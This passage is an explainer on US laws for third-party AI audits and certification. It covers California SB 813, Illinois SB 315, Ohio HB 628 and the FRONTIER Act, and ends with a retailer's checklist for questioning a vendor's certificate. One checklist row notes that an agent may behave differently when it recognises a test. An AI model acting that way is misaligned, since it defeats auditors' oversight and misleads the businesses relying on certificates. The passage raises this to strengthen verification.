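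As of early December 2026, no US law seems to shield AI companies from liability in return for verification. California came closest with its bill SB 813. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that the original idea behind SB 813 and similar bills was to let companies volunteer for certification in exchange for some protection from lawsuits. The 2025 version of SB 813 offered certified systems an affirmative defence against certain claims, according to the law firm Pillsbury, but legislators later removed the defence.

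Governor Gavin Newsom signed a weakened version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Its final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit under a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by AI. If the scalded customer sued, the vendor could cite its audit, and she could reply that the auditor never asked the agent about safety. Verification is voluntary and, under the law, doesn't count as the state's endorsement. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for verifiers.

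SB 813 lets verifiers charge market rates to the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a pass, though a verifier may still want to please a company that could hire it again next year.

A companion law, AB 1405, requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that from then on, only registered auditors may do the audits the law covers. According to CalMatters, they may not audit a company if a financial or business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An auditor that also sold the company insurance might break this rule. OpenAI supported both laws, but the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that separate Californian rules could fragment the market while wider standards are still developing.

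The American laws and bills differ in whether they verify systems or companies:

| Measure | Status | What outsiders check | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026 | Mainly a company's controls and processes for an AI system | Voluntary; relevant evidence in court |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026 | Whether large AI developers follow their own safety protocols | Compulsory yearly audit |
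| Ohio HB 628 | In committee since February 2026 | AI models and applications, with some checks on the company | Voluntary; presumption against liability |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | In committee since July 2026 | Developers' safety frameworks, governance and safeguards | Compulsory for the largest developers |

California's law is hard to classify. An earlier draft, as described by the California Assembly, covered audits of an AI system or model itself. The final version defines a covered audit as an audit of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law, which an auditor could carry out without running an agent. But verifiers must still be experts in the risks of AI systems, so the agency's criteria may encourage them to test how those systems behave.

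The Illinois law is clearer. It requires yearly independent audits of major developers of the most advanced AI, according to *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026). The audits check developers against their own protocols, as the law firm Akerman explains, so a developer with undemanding protocols could pass easily.

The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring an assessment of whether safeguards reduce catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says this requirement would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The summary mentions no protection from lawsuits. The bill would stop states from imposing new auditing duties on developers for catastrophic risks, but states could still regulate how businesses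 use AI. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to House committees on 23 July.

The Ohio bill comes closest of the four to certifying an agent. Verifiers would have to propose measurable outcomes and targets for the AI applications they check, so a certificate could cover how often an agent gives dangerous advice. But BillTrack50 lists no action since the bill went to committee on 4 February, and Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported in November that lawmakers would probably miss their December deadline. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce the bill.

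Other states are at earlier stages. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The Minnesota Legislature has published a bill to license verifiers.

The caution about liability shields seems justified for now. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from CDT, a technology-policy group in Washington, notes that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure is still very difficult. A court has much more room to take this into account when it treats an audit as one piece of evidence than when it is bound by a presumption.

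### Questions for a certificate holder

The retailer can ask its vendor these questions before it relies on a certificate:

| Question | Weakness behind it |
|---|---|
| Which version of the agent did the assessor examine, with which tools and settings? | A certificate for "the support agent" may describe a demonstration version that can't pay refunds |
| How many applicants has the certifier refused, and how many certificates has it withdrawn? | A lenient certifier attracts weak vendors; TRUSTe withdrew only two certificates in its first ten years, Edelman reports |
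| What else does the certifier sell you, and who pays the insurance claims? | A certifier that earns money from a pass but bears few losses has a reason to be lenient |
| May we read the full report, including failed tests and earlier attempts? | A bad agent can get a clean record if the vendor tests enough versions |
| How many distinct situations did the tests include, and what failure rate do they rule out? | Thousands of tests may be variants of a few hundred |
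| How long did skilled attackers try, and how often did they succeed? | A low failure rate with ordinary customers says little about fraudsters |
| Has anyone tested the live service without warning you? | An agent may behave differently when it recognises a test |
| When was the latest retest, and what has changed since? | TRUSTe skipped promised reviews, and a model can change overnight |
| Which of our tasks and customers did the tests leave out? | A pass at a kettle shop may not carry over to trade-ins of used phones |
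| Will you pay for mistakes above the certified rate? | A certificate is not a warranty, and insurance may exclude the retailer's losses |

Asking the last question also helps against adverse selection. Suppose the certificate implies at most 600 wrong payments a year, and the vendor promises to reimburse the retailer $60 for each one above that number. A vendor whose agent makes 500 wrong payments would owe nothing, but one whose agent makes 1,200 would owe $36,000, so a vendor that knows its agent is bad will be reluctant to agree. The two sides would have to estimate the number of wrong payments, for example by inspecting returned goods from a random sample of claims, and the contract should specify who does the counting.
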